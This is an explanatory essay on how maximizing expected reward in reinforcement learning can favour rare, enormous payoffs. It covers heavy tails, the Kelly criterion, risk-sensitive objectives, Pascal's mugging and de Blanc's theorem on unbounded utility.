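# When maximizing expected reward leads agents to gamble on rare, enormous payoffs

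## What does it mean to maximize expected return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal that rates how well it is doing. Its choices usually have uncertain outcomes, and the usual way to rank them is by their average outcome, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Economists and philosophers have argued for centuries about this rule, which they call expected value. A well-known problem with it is that an outcome that almost never happens can be large enough to largely determine the average. An agent that ranks its options by their averages will then give up a sure gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

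People disagree about whether gambling on rare, enormous payoffs is a mistake, whether trained systems do it, and what developers might optimize instead. These disputes start from one formula and a few terms.

### The standard objective

The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a program playing a game, a thermostat, or a language model writing an answer. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat set to 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from a starting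 state to an end, and the return is the total reward over that run. A thermostat that keeps the room in range for 50 of an episode's 60 steps has a return of 50.

The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, because the environment is partly random and the policy may be too. The standard objective therefore averages over them. It asks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

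Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps of the episode, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also read γ as a survival rate, with the agent planning as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. In tasks of known length, designers can set γ to 1, which makes the expected return the average total reward.

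In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe expected return as the average over infinitely many runs of a policy, and warn that one agent's experience over a long run may differ considerably from this average.

### A sure 1 against one chance in a million

Suppose an episode has one choice. Option A gives a reward of 1 for certain. Option B gives a reward of 2,000,000 with probability one in a million, and otherwise nothing.

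B's mean is 0.000001 × 2,000,000 = 2. Its median, the middle outcome when all outcomes are ranked, is 0. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.000001 × 2,000,000² − 2² = 3,999,996. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, just under 2,000, or about a thousand times the mean. Option A has a mean and median of 1 and a variance of 0.

An agent that follows the standard objective compares the expected returns, 2 for B and 1 for A, and picks B. The objective doesn't depend on the median or the standard deviation, so the agent would rank B the same if B paid 2 every time. Even if the agent takes B a thousand times, it ends up with nothing in 99.9 percent of cases, although its expected total is 2,000. A thousand rounds of A would guarantee 1,000.

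Discounting doesn't prevent this either, because it reduces payoffs according to how late they arrive, not how unlikely they are. If B's prize came 69 steps later than A's, a γ of 0.99 would be just enough to give A the higher expected return. If both payoffs arrive at the same time, B's expected return is twice A's at any γ above zero.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. For a quantity X, the upper tail can be described by P(X > x), the probability that X exceeds some large number x. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formally defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A distribution that fails this condition is light-tailed.

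Human height is light-tailed, while social media followings are heavy-tailed. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary class of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. The height total probably comes from a room full of people around six feet tall, whereas the follower total probably comes from one celebrity with about a million followers and 49 students who hardly affect the sum.

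Two distributions can have the same mean but very different tails. A Pareto distribution, the textbook heavy-tailed case, has a mean of 2 when the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1. A draw from it exceeds 1,000 once in a million times on average. For an exponential distribution with the same mean, the probability of exceeding 1,000 is e^(−500), a decimal point followed by more than 200 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

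Strictly speaking, option B is not heavy-tailed, because it can never pay more than 2,000,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same holds for any quantity with a finite set of possible values. They count such a quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. Option B has only two outcomes, so it is better thought of as a minimal example of how a rare payoff can supply the entire mean.

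### Attitudes to risk, and to what

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payoff that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, the certainty equivalent of option B is 2, its average payoff. It is lower for a risk-averse agent and higher for a risk-seeking one. An agent chooses B over A if its certainty equivalent for B is above 1, and A if it is below 1. An agent therefore doesn't have to be risk-seeking to choose B. A risk-neutral agent chooses it, and so does a mildly risk-averse agent that values B at, say, 1.5.

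Whether an agent counts as risk-averse or risk-neutral depends on the quantity in which its payoffs are measured. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that prefers 40 dollars for sure to a 50% chance of 100 dollars. The gamble is worth 50 dollars on average, so this AI is risk-averse in dollars, but it may still be risk-neutral in some other quantity.

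The quantity to maximize is usually taken to be utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. In this theory, a utility function assigns a number to each consequence, and the agent ought to maximize the average of those numbers. Such an agent is risk-neutral in utility by definition, but it can still be cautious about money. Suppose its utility is the square root of its dollars. The sure 40 dollars then has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the agent takes the 40 dollars. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble, the sure amount it would value equally, is 25 dollars. The agent is cautious about money only because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.

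Reward is a third quantity, which people often confuse with money and utility. Murphy treats maximizing summed reward as a case of maximizing expected utility, with reward as the utility. But the designer decides how reward relates to money, and may choose to maximize something other than average reward. Three agents facing the running example, with payoffs now in dollars, show how the attitudes differ.

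| What the agent maximizes | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, with a reward of 1 per dollar | 1 | 2 | B | Neutral in reward and in dollars |
| Average reward, where the reward is the square root of the dollars | 1 | 0.0014 | A | Neutral in reward, averse in dollars |
| Average utility, where the reward is 1 per dollar and utility is the square root of the return | 1 | 0.0014 | A | Neutral in utility, averse in reward and in dollars |

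The two cautious agents make the same choice here, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell whether the caution comes from the reward or from how the agent uses it.

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) builds the separation into its objective. One function converts an episode's return into utility. Another adjusts each outcome's weight according to its rank among all possible outcomes, which allows for measures such as CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of cases. If both functions leave their inputs unchanged, the objective reduces to the standard one. If the weighting function changes the weights, the agent is generally no longer risk-neutral even in utility, so expected-utility maximizers have this neutrality but not every coherent-looking design does.

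### Rewards learned from people

A designer can write down the reward for a thermostat, but nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, on these comparisons to score any answer. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true value of the answer. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error from sources such as too little data and human biases.

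Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. In the terms of the standard objective, the language model is the policy, a whole answer is one action, and a prompt with its answer is an episode. Because each answer gets a single reward, there is little reason to discount, and implementations usually set γ to 1, which makes the return equal to the score. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT made famous, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes add training on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no learned score is needed.

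Because the score contains errors, developers rarely maximize it without restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and they measure the move by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows as P puts weight on things that Q makes rare. The RLHF objective becomes

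E[reward] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose, according to Kwa and colleagues, is to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned, where its errors are hopefully small.

In the running example, suppose the starting policy chooses B 1 percent of the time. Under the best policy given the penalty, each option's probability is its starting probability times e^(expected reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 1, the agent chooses B about 2.7 percent of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99 percent. The penalty discourages change from the starting policy, which is easy to mistake for risk aversion. It depends on how unusual an action was under the starting policy, not on how widely the action's payoffs vary. A starting policy that already gambled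 half the time could move to always gambling with only a small penalty.

### The training objective and the trained system's preferences

All of these formulas describe how developers score policies during training, not what the finished system prefers. Training adjusts the system's parameters toward whatever scored well in the sampled episodes. Afterwards, the system acts on those parameters, usually without receiving any reward. When it comes to gambles, its preferences are the pattern in its choices, such as whether it takes A or B, or the 40 dollars or the half chance of 100. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this pattern maximizes expected reward, let alone expected money.

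Training that is risk-neutral in reward can produce an agent that is risk-averse in money, even when it works exactly as planned. Suppose a developer presents an agent with many choices like A against B, and gives a reward of 1 for taking the sure payoff and 0 for taking the gamble. The training objective is still to maximize expected reward, but a successful run produces an agent that turns down long shots for money. Forethought's proposal relies on this difference. Forethought recommends that AI companies try to train their systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, whatever those systems ultimately value. It is optimistic partly because such behaviour is easy to reward accurately, but it acknowledges that current techniques are imprecise and that developers should not expect to hit an exact target.

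Training an agent on expected return can also fail to produce the policy that maximizes it. Baumann and colleagues discuss a game in which an agent repeatedly stakes a share of its wealth on a fair coin flip. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake and tails takes away 40 percent. The average gain is 5 percent of the stake, so an agent maximizes expected return by staking everything every time. The paper reports an earlier experiment that used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn the game. The resulting policies did not stake everything every time, and they lost money over time, though less than they would have by staking everything. This is one small game, and the departure may owe more to how the algorithm works than to any preference. Still, it shows that we can't conclude a system will take option B just because developers trained it on expected reward, so someone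 has to offer it the choice to find out.

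## When does an average come mostly from outcomes that almost never happen?

Option B gets its entire mean from one rare payoff. Rare payoffs also account for most of the mean when prizes keep doubling, when payoffs follow a power law, and when an agent repeatedly bets its winnings, but this is harder to see because those gambles have many outcomes.

### The St Petersburg game

Daniel Bernoulli and others studied the oldest example in the eighteenth century. As *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* sets out the rules, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss N, the player receives 2^N. The prize is therefore 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The mean is

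(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each prize is twice as large and half as likely as the one before, so each adds exactly 1 to the mean. Because the prizes have no upper limit, the mean is infinite. Yet half of players win 2, three quarters win 4 or less, and only one in 512 wins more than 1,000. An agent that maximizes expected return would give up any guaranteed sum to play once.

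No casino could pay unlimited prizes, so suppose it caps them at 2^20, about a million. The mean falls to 21, and 11 of those 21 come from prizes above 1,024, which have a combined probability of one in 1,024. Raising the cap to 2^40, about a trillion, almost doubles the mean to 41, even though the two games differ only when a player throws at least 20 heads in a row, which happens about once in a million games.

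Bernoulli proposed that people should average the logarithm of their money rather than the money itself. The uncapped game is then worth as much as a guaranteed payment of 4 to a player who owns nothing else.

### Power-law payoffs

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution whose probability density at x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare. If the smallest possible payoff is 1, the probability of exceeding x is x^(−(α−1)). The mean is (α−1)/(α−2) when α is above 2 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is finite only when α is above 3. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that exponents of 3 or less are quite common in nature.

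We can also calculate how much of the mean the rare payoffs supply. Payoffs above x contribute a share x^(−(α−2)) of it. Combining this with the probability of exceeding x gives the share that comes from the top fraction p of outcomes:

share = p^((α−2)/(α−1))

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman applies this relationship to wealth in the United States. With an exponent of 2.1, the richest 20 percent of people hold about 86 percent of the wealth. An exponent of about 2.16 gives the familiar rule that 20 percent hold 80 percent. The same formula gives the following shares for rarer outcomes.

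| Exponent α | Median | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% | Share from the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 2.16 | 1.82 | 7.2 | 53% | 15% |
| 2.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 66% | 28% |
| 2.01 | 1.99 | 101 | 96% | 87% |

Rare outcomes account for most of a Pareto distribution's mean only when the exponent is close to 2. The distribution described earlier, with a mean of 2, has an exponent of 3 and gets a tenth of its mean from the top 1 percent of outcomes. So a heavy tail alone doesn't make an average misleading. At an exponent of 2.1, the top 1 percent contributes two thirds of the mean, and a small error in the exponent changes the mean a great deal. If the true exponent is 2.05, the mean is 21 instead of 11, while the median moves only from 1.88 to 1.94.

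When a power law's exponent α is 2 or below, the mean is infinite, and the average of any sample depends on its few largest values. According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, the largest of N draws exceeds the typical one by a factor that grows as N^(1/(α−1)). With an exponent of 1.5, this factor is N², so the largest of a thousand draws is on the order of a million times the typical one. Collecting more data doesn't make the average converge, because larger samples tend to contain larger extremes.

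### Betting everything, again and again

Rare outcomes can also dominate the mean even when no single bet is extreme. In the coin game described earlier, heads adds 50 percent to the stake and tails takes away 40 percent. An agent that stakes all its wealth every round gains 5 percent a round on average, so over 100 rounds its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.05^100, or about 131.

The median run of 100 rounds has 50 heads and 50 tails and leaves 0.5 percent of the starting wealth, because each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. An agent needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens about 14 percent of the time. More than half of the mean comes from runs with 71 or more heads, which have a probability of about one in 62,000 and each multiply the starting wealth by more than a million. So 100 bets on an ordinary coin closely resemble option B.

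A process is non-ergodic when the average over many agents differs from what one agent experiences over time. If a huge number of agents play the coin game, their average wealth grows by 5 percent a round because a shrinking group becomes enormously rich. A single agent that keeps playing loses about 5 percent a round in the long run and almost certainly ends up with next to nothing.

The agent can do better by staking only a fraction f of its wealth each round. Heads then multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Over a long run the two come up about equally often, so what matters is their product:

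(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

The product is largest when the fraction of wealth staked, f, is 0.25, where the slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero. The typical agent's wealth then grows by 1.25 percent every two rounds, or about 0.6 percent a round. At a stake of 50 percent the growth is zero, and above that the typical agent loses money. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. For a double-or-nothing bet that wins with probability p, the Kelly stake is 2p − 1 of one's wealth, or 20 percent at a 60 percent chance of winning.

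Some apparent failures of expected return have a simpler cause. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points, while a direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90. On each direct trip, however, there is a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route still averages about 89 points per trip, so it looks better, but a robot that always takes it has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips.

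The mistake in this example is to average over one trip when the robot will make many. A robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 trips on average before it is destroyed, so its expected total can never exceed 8,910 points. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on, so an agent that maximized expected return over a long enough episode would choose it. Lengthening the episode doesn't help in the coin game, where staking everything maximizes expected wealth over any number of rounds.

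It doesn't turn an agent away from option B either. B's payoffs add rather than multiply, so someone who takes B often enough will eventually average close to 2 per round. After ten million rounds, B has about a 93 percent chance of being ahead of A, but few agents get that many rounds.

### Training an agent on the coin game

A trained agent has to estimate the mean from a limited number of episodes, so it may never see the outcomes that contribute most to it. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2025) tested this in practice with the PPO experiment mentioned earlier. Their agent started with 100, and its reward in each round was the amount it won or lost. After 100,000 training episodes with PPO's standard settings, the researchers ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

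Over the first 100 runs, the median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. A steady stake of about 69 percent would produce the same median, so the agent had learned to bet far too much for long-run growth. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,010, because the first 100 had missed most of the jackpots. If the agent had staked everything, its expected final wealth would have been about 10^23, which no feasible number of simulations could have confirmed.

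The simplest remedy is to change the reward. When the researchers rewarded the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth, the median over 100 runs rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. That mean is lower than the original policy's 48,010 over a million runs, as we would expect from an agent that trades rare jackpots for steady growth. The median was still well below the roughly 50,000 that the best constant stake would have given, and in some training runs the agent got stuck staking nothing.

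The logarithm works here because we know how the game behaves. When nobody knows that, Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable transformation from data. They record one run, measure how the size of a typical change in return depends on the current return, and build a function that shrinks the return most where the changes are largest. In the coin game, changes are proportional to wealth, so this should produce something close to a logarithm. An agent trained on the learned transformation reached a median of about 17,517. They also tried an exponential transformation that is popular in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, but with its risk-averse form, the agent always learned to stake nothing.

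The learned transformation also helped on two standard control tasks in which the equipment changed between training and testing. It helped slightly with balancing a pole and made a large difference for a robot arm with a lengthened link, where the standard method scored close to the minimum.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary reward but add a second term to the objective:

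(1 − λ) · expected return + λ · long-run growth rate

The setting λ ranges from 0, the standard objective, to 1, which counts only growth. The natural measure of growth is the geometric mean, the constant factor per step that would produce the same final result. The geometric mean fails when rewards are negative, so Sheng and Baumann approximate it by summing the rewards over a short window of N steps and taking the Nth root, keeping the sign. In a simulated moon landing, every nonzero λ they tried beat the standard method, and in pole balancing most did. Neither task offers rare, enormous payoffs, so they provide little evidence about how the method handles such gambles. The coin game is more relevant, and Baumann and colleagues report that an agent trained with λ at 1 learned to win it.

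Their tutorial describes a third method, which makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode and learn from its final wealth. In a simple test where the agent chose between a safe and a risky multiplier of wealth, this method moved the point at which it switched between them close to the point that maximizes growth. According to the tutorial, researchers have so far applied all three methods only to relatively simple environments.

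### Is growth the right thing to maximize?

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that an investor who maximizes growth will almost certainly end up richer than others over a long enough sequence of bets. But in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he denied that this makes the strategy best for everyone. He argued that an investor whose utility is a power of wealth should not follow it, however long the sequence. In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that the growth maximizer will probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but saw no reason to change those tastes.

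The best stake in the coin game depends heavily on the agent's utility function. For each utility function below, the best stake is the same in every round, regardless of how many rounds remain, so a longer game does not move the other agents closer to the growth-maximizing stake.

| What the agent averages | Best stake | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Mean wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
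| Wealth | 100% | 0.005 × start | 131 × start |
| Square root of wealth | 50% | 1 × start | 11.8 × start |
| Logarithm of wealth | 25% | 1.9 × start | 3.5 × start |
| −1/wealth | 12.5% | 1.6 × start | 1.9 × start |

An agent with square-root utility is risk-averse in money, but it still accepts a strategy with no typical growth because the higher mean makes up for this in expected utility.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but argues that they don't detract from the practical value of maximizing growth. He quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who pointed out that the growth maximizer's wealth almost surely overtakes that of an investor with a different fixed strategy and then stays ahead forever. It seems fair to call this doing better in the long run, even if the strategy doesn't suit an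 investor with a short life or urgent expenses.

However, long-run results can take hundreds of rounds to appear. In the coin game, an agent with the 25 percent stake still has a 31 percent chance of being behind after 100 rounds, and needs nearly 900 rounds to bring this down to 5 percent. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent. In 1,000 trials, each starting with a wealth of 1,000, the Kelly strategy ended with more than 100,000 in 166 trials, but with only 18 in the worst trial. Betting half as much raised the share of trials that ended ahead from 87 to 95 percent, but lowered the median final wealth from 17,269 to 8,043.

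A more ambitious defence holds that growth isn't a matter of taste. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that the right quantity to average is wealth itself when gains add up and its logarithm when they multiply. On this view, Bernoulli's logarithm is a growth rate. Peters, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, complains that the freedom to choose any utility function can be abused to justify recklessness.

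Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory applies to single decisions and needs no assumption about averages over time. They also show that maximizing growth can lead to very bad choices. Suppose someone has 10,000 dollars and faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides their wealth by 1,000, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies their wealth by 10, except that with a probability of one in 10,000 it divides it by 10^200,000. B gives a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending with 10 million dollars, but A has the higher average growth rate. Taking logarithms makes the average insensitive to rare jackpots, but here a rare disaster dominates it.

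People seem to adapt their choices to how their wealth changes. Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that their subjects' choices fitted a nearly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and a nearly linear one when gambles added to it. Doctor and colleagues, discussing an early version of the study, objected that multiplicative gambles are also harder to assess, which could explain why subjects were more cautious with them. Evidence about how people choose also cannot establish how an agent ought to choose, so Samuelson's objection still holds as a point about rationality. Growth is best seen as a sensible aim for an agent that reinvests its gains and expects to play for a long time.

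### Small errors in probability, large errors in the mean

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the odds. In practice it has to estimate them, and so does anyone trying to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent thinks a gamble has a mean of m. Now take a tiny probability ε away from its existing outcomes, in proportion, and give it to a payoff of M/ε. The new mean is

(1 − ε)·m + ε·(M/ε) = (1 − ε)·m + M

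The mean has risen by almost exactly M, and ε can be as small as we like. With ε at one in a billion and a payoff of 2 billion, the mean rises by 2, enough to give a worthless option a higher mean than option A, even though no event's probability has changed by more than one in a billion. This makes expected-value maximizers vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment.

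The running example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If B's chance of winning is one in a million, its mean is 2 and the agent takes it. If the chance is 0.4 in a million, the mean is 0.8 and the agent takes A. Even a million trials of B would barely distinguish the two cases, since they would produce no wins 37 percent of the time in the first case and 67 percent of the time in the second. An observer who knew the agent's objective exactly could therefore still fail to predict its choice.

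Statisticians call an estimate robust if small changes in the distribution behind the data change the estimate only slightly. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, 2012) explains that the mean fails the classical version of this test, while value at risk essentially passes it. Value at risk is a quantile, a cut-off such as the loss that a portfolio exceeds only 1 percent of the time. The median is also a quantile. If we move a probability of 0.001 to a new payoff, the new median lies between the old 49.9th and 50.1st percentiles, no matter how large that payoff is.

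*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) shows the difference between value at risk and CVaR using 1,000 loss scenarios for a real portfolio. At the 99 percent level, the value at risk was 8.887 million dollars and the CVaR was 9.291 million. Adding a single new scenario had a limited effect on the value at risk, however large the loss, but its effect on the CVaR kept growing with the loss. Because CVaR averages only the worst cases, it is unaffected by rare jackpots but still sensitive to rare disasters.

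Quantiles also have weaknesses. They can jump when a distribution has a gap. Raising the chance of winning 1,000 from 49.9 to 50.1 percent, for example, moves the median from 0 to 1,000. Quantiles also don't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. An agent that maximized its median payoff would give up a sure 1 for a gamble with a 60 percent chance of 1.01 and a 40 percent chance of losing a million. For this reason, Krätschmer and colleagues object to treating robustness as pass or fail. Two distributions can be close by the classical standard and have completely different tails, so a measure that passes has to be nearly insensitive to the tails, which is dangerous in a financial crisis. They propose a scale from full robustness to full sensitivity to the tails.

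They also show that the mean is stable under a stricter standard of closeness, the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far. Moving a probability of ε by a distance of M/ε is a change of M by this measure. But we can only know that two distributions are close in this sense if we already know a lot about their tails.

Bounding utility also limits how much rare outcomes can affect the average. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, moving a probability of ε from one outcome to another changes expected utility by at most ε, however large the payoff. Unlike a quantile, expected utility still takes every outcome into account. Logarithmic utility doesn't limit the effect of rare outcomes because it is unbounded both above and below. With probability ε, a payoff of e^(M/ε) shifts expected log utility as much as a payoff of M/ε shifts the mean.

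Suppose an agent's utility for a payoff x is x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. To this agent, option A is worth about 0.001 and option B about 0.000001. It would choose B only if the chance of winning rose to about one in a thousand, however large the prize. We could predict its choice without knowing whether the chance is one in a million or ten in a million.

A ceiling only changes the agent's choice if it is low enough. If we replace the 1,000 in the formula with a billion, the utility function is almost a straight line for payoffs up to 2,000,000. B is then worth about twice as much as A, so the agent still takes the long shot.

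## Is it rational to chase a tiny chance of an enormous payoff?

An agent with a low enough ceiling on its utility turns down option B. Philosophers have debated whether this is right, mostly using examples with far longer odds and far larger prizes. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite prize such that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure good.

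An agent's choice between A and B doesn't settle whether it is fanatical. The agent with square-root utility described earlier values B far below A, yet it would give up A for a one-in-a-million chance of anything above a trillion. An agent avoids fanaticism only if there is some sure good and some probability of winning for which no prize is large enough to make it gamble.

### Pascal's mugging

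In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth betting on God's existence. A common reply is that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, so the infinite rewards cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) told a version without infinities. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless you hand over five dollars.

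The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger, but still finite. An agent that minimizes expected deaths should pay the stranger unless the probability that the stranger is telling the truth is about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 or less.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger will return with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will return with 20,000. So the mugger stops offering money and claims that he can magically grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do this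 at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. When Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

Unlike option B, the mugging lets the mugger choose the prize after hearing the odds. If Pascal names a fixed probability, the mugger can always offer a prize large enough to make the deal worth taking in expectation. Pascal's only protection is to lower the probability at least as fast as the prize grows, as he did when the mugger was offering money.

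### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, might seem to lower the probability in the right way. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of it, treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives an n-bit program a starting probability of about 2^(−n). A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to specify therefore starts about a million times less likely.

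This is enough to deal with muggers who promise relatively modest payoffs. In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a stranger offers to save 10^100 lives. Fully specifying the stranger's mind and the laws of his home universe would plausibly take more than 332 bits, which would put the probability that his offer is real below 2^(−332), or about 10^(−100). The offer is then worth less than one life on average. For the same reason, Yudkowsky considers Bostrom's prize of 10^18 days too small to cause trouble.

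The penalty fails when a short description can specify a much larger number. If the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, the hypothesis would have to be more than 3 × 10^100 bits long for the penalty to offset the prize. But a very short program can compute that number, and the stranger's universe takes no longer to describe than before. Each extra bit halves the probability, but a few extra bits can turn 3↑↑3 into 3↑↑↑3.

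The stranger might instead do the opposite of what he promises, but Yudkowsky argues that the two possibilities need not cancel, because nothing makes their probabilities exactly equal. With stakes this large, even a minuscule difference in probability would determine the agent's choice.

### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that takes every simple hypothesis seriously has this problem even if it never meets a mugger. Its hypotheses include some that nobody has ever voiced, in which its next action has an enormous effect. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that such an agent's expected utilities don't exist if its utility is unbounded.

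In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one, k. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. If we number all programs, there must be a computable formula that gives a positive lower limit on each hypothesis's probability from its program's number. Halving the probability with each successive program is slow enough.
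- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can compute.

The expected utility of trying k is the sum of probability times utility over all hypotheses. De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms in this sum have an absolute value of at least 1.

Let M(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces when given k, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function f, M(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise some computable function F would always stay above M. We could then write a program that looks up its own number, p, and outputs F(p). M(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts F staying above M.

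For any program that finishes on the new input k, we can build a hypothesis that fits all the data so far but returns, for k, an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. This construction is mechanical, so some computable function q(n) is at least as large as 1 divided by the probability of any hypothesis built from the first n programs. M exceeds q infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger in absolute value than 1 divided by their probability. Each of these contributes a term of at least 1 in absolute value to the sum. The sum therefore can't converge, because the terms of a convergent sum must shrink towards zero.

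The expected value of a bounded utility function always converges, so in this setting a computable utility function has well-defined expected values exactly when it is bounded. Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and care about everything they will perceive. For these agents, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined if the utility function is unbounded only above, and always undefined if the function is unbounded in both directions.

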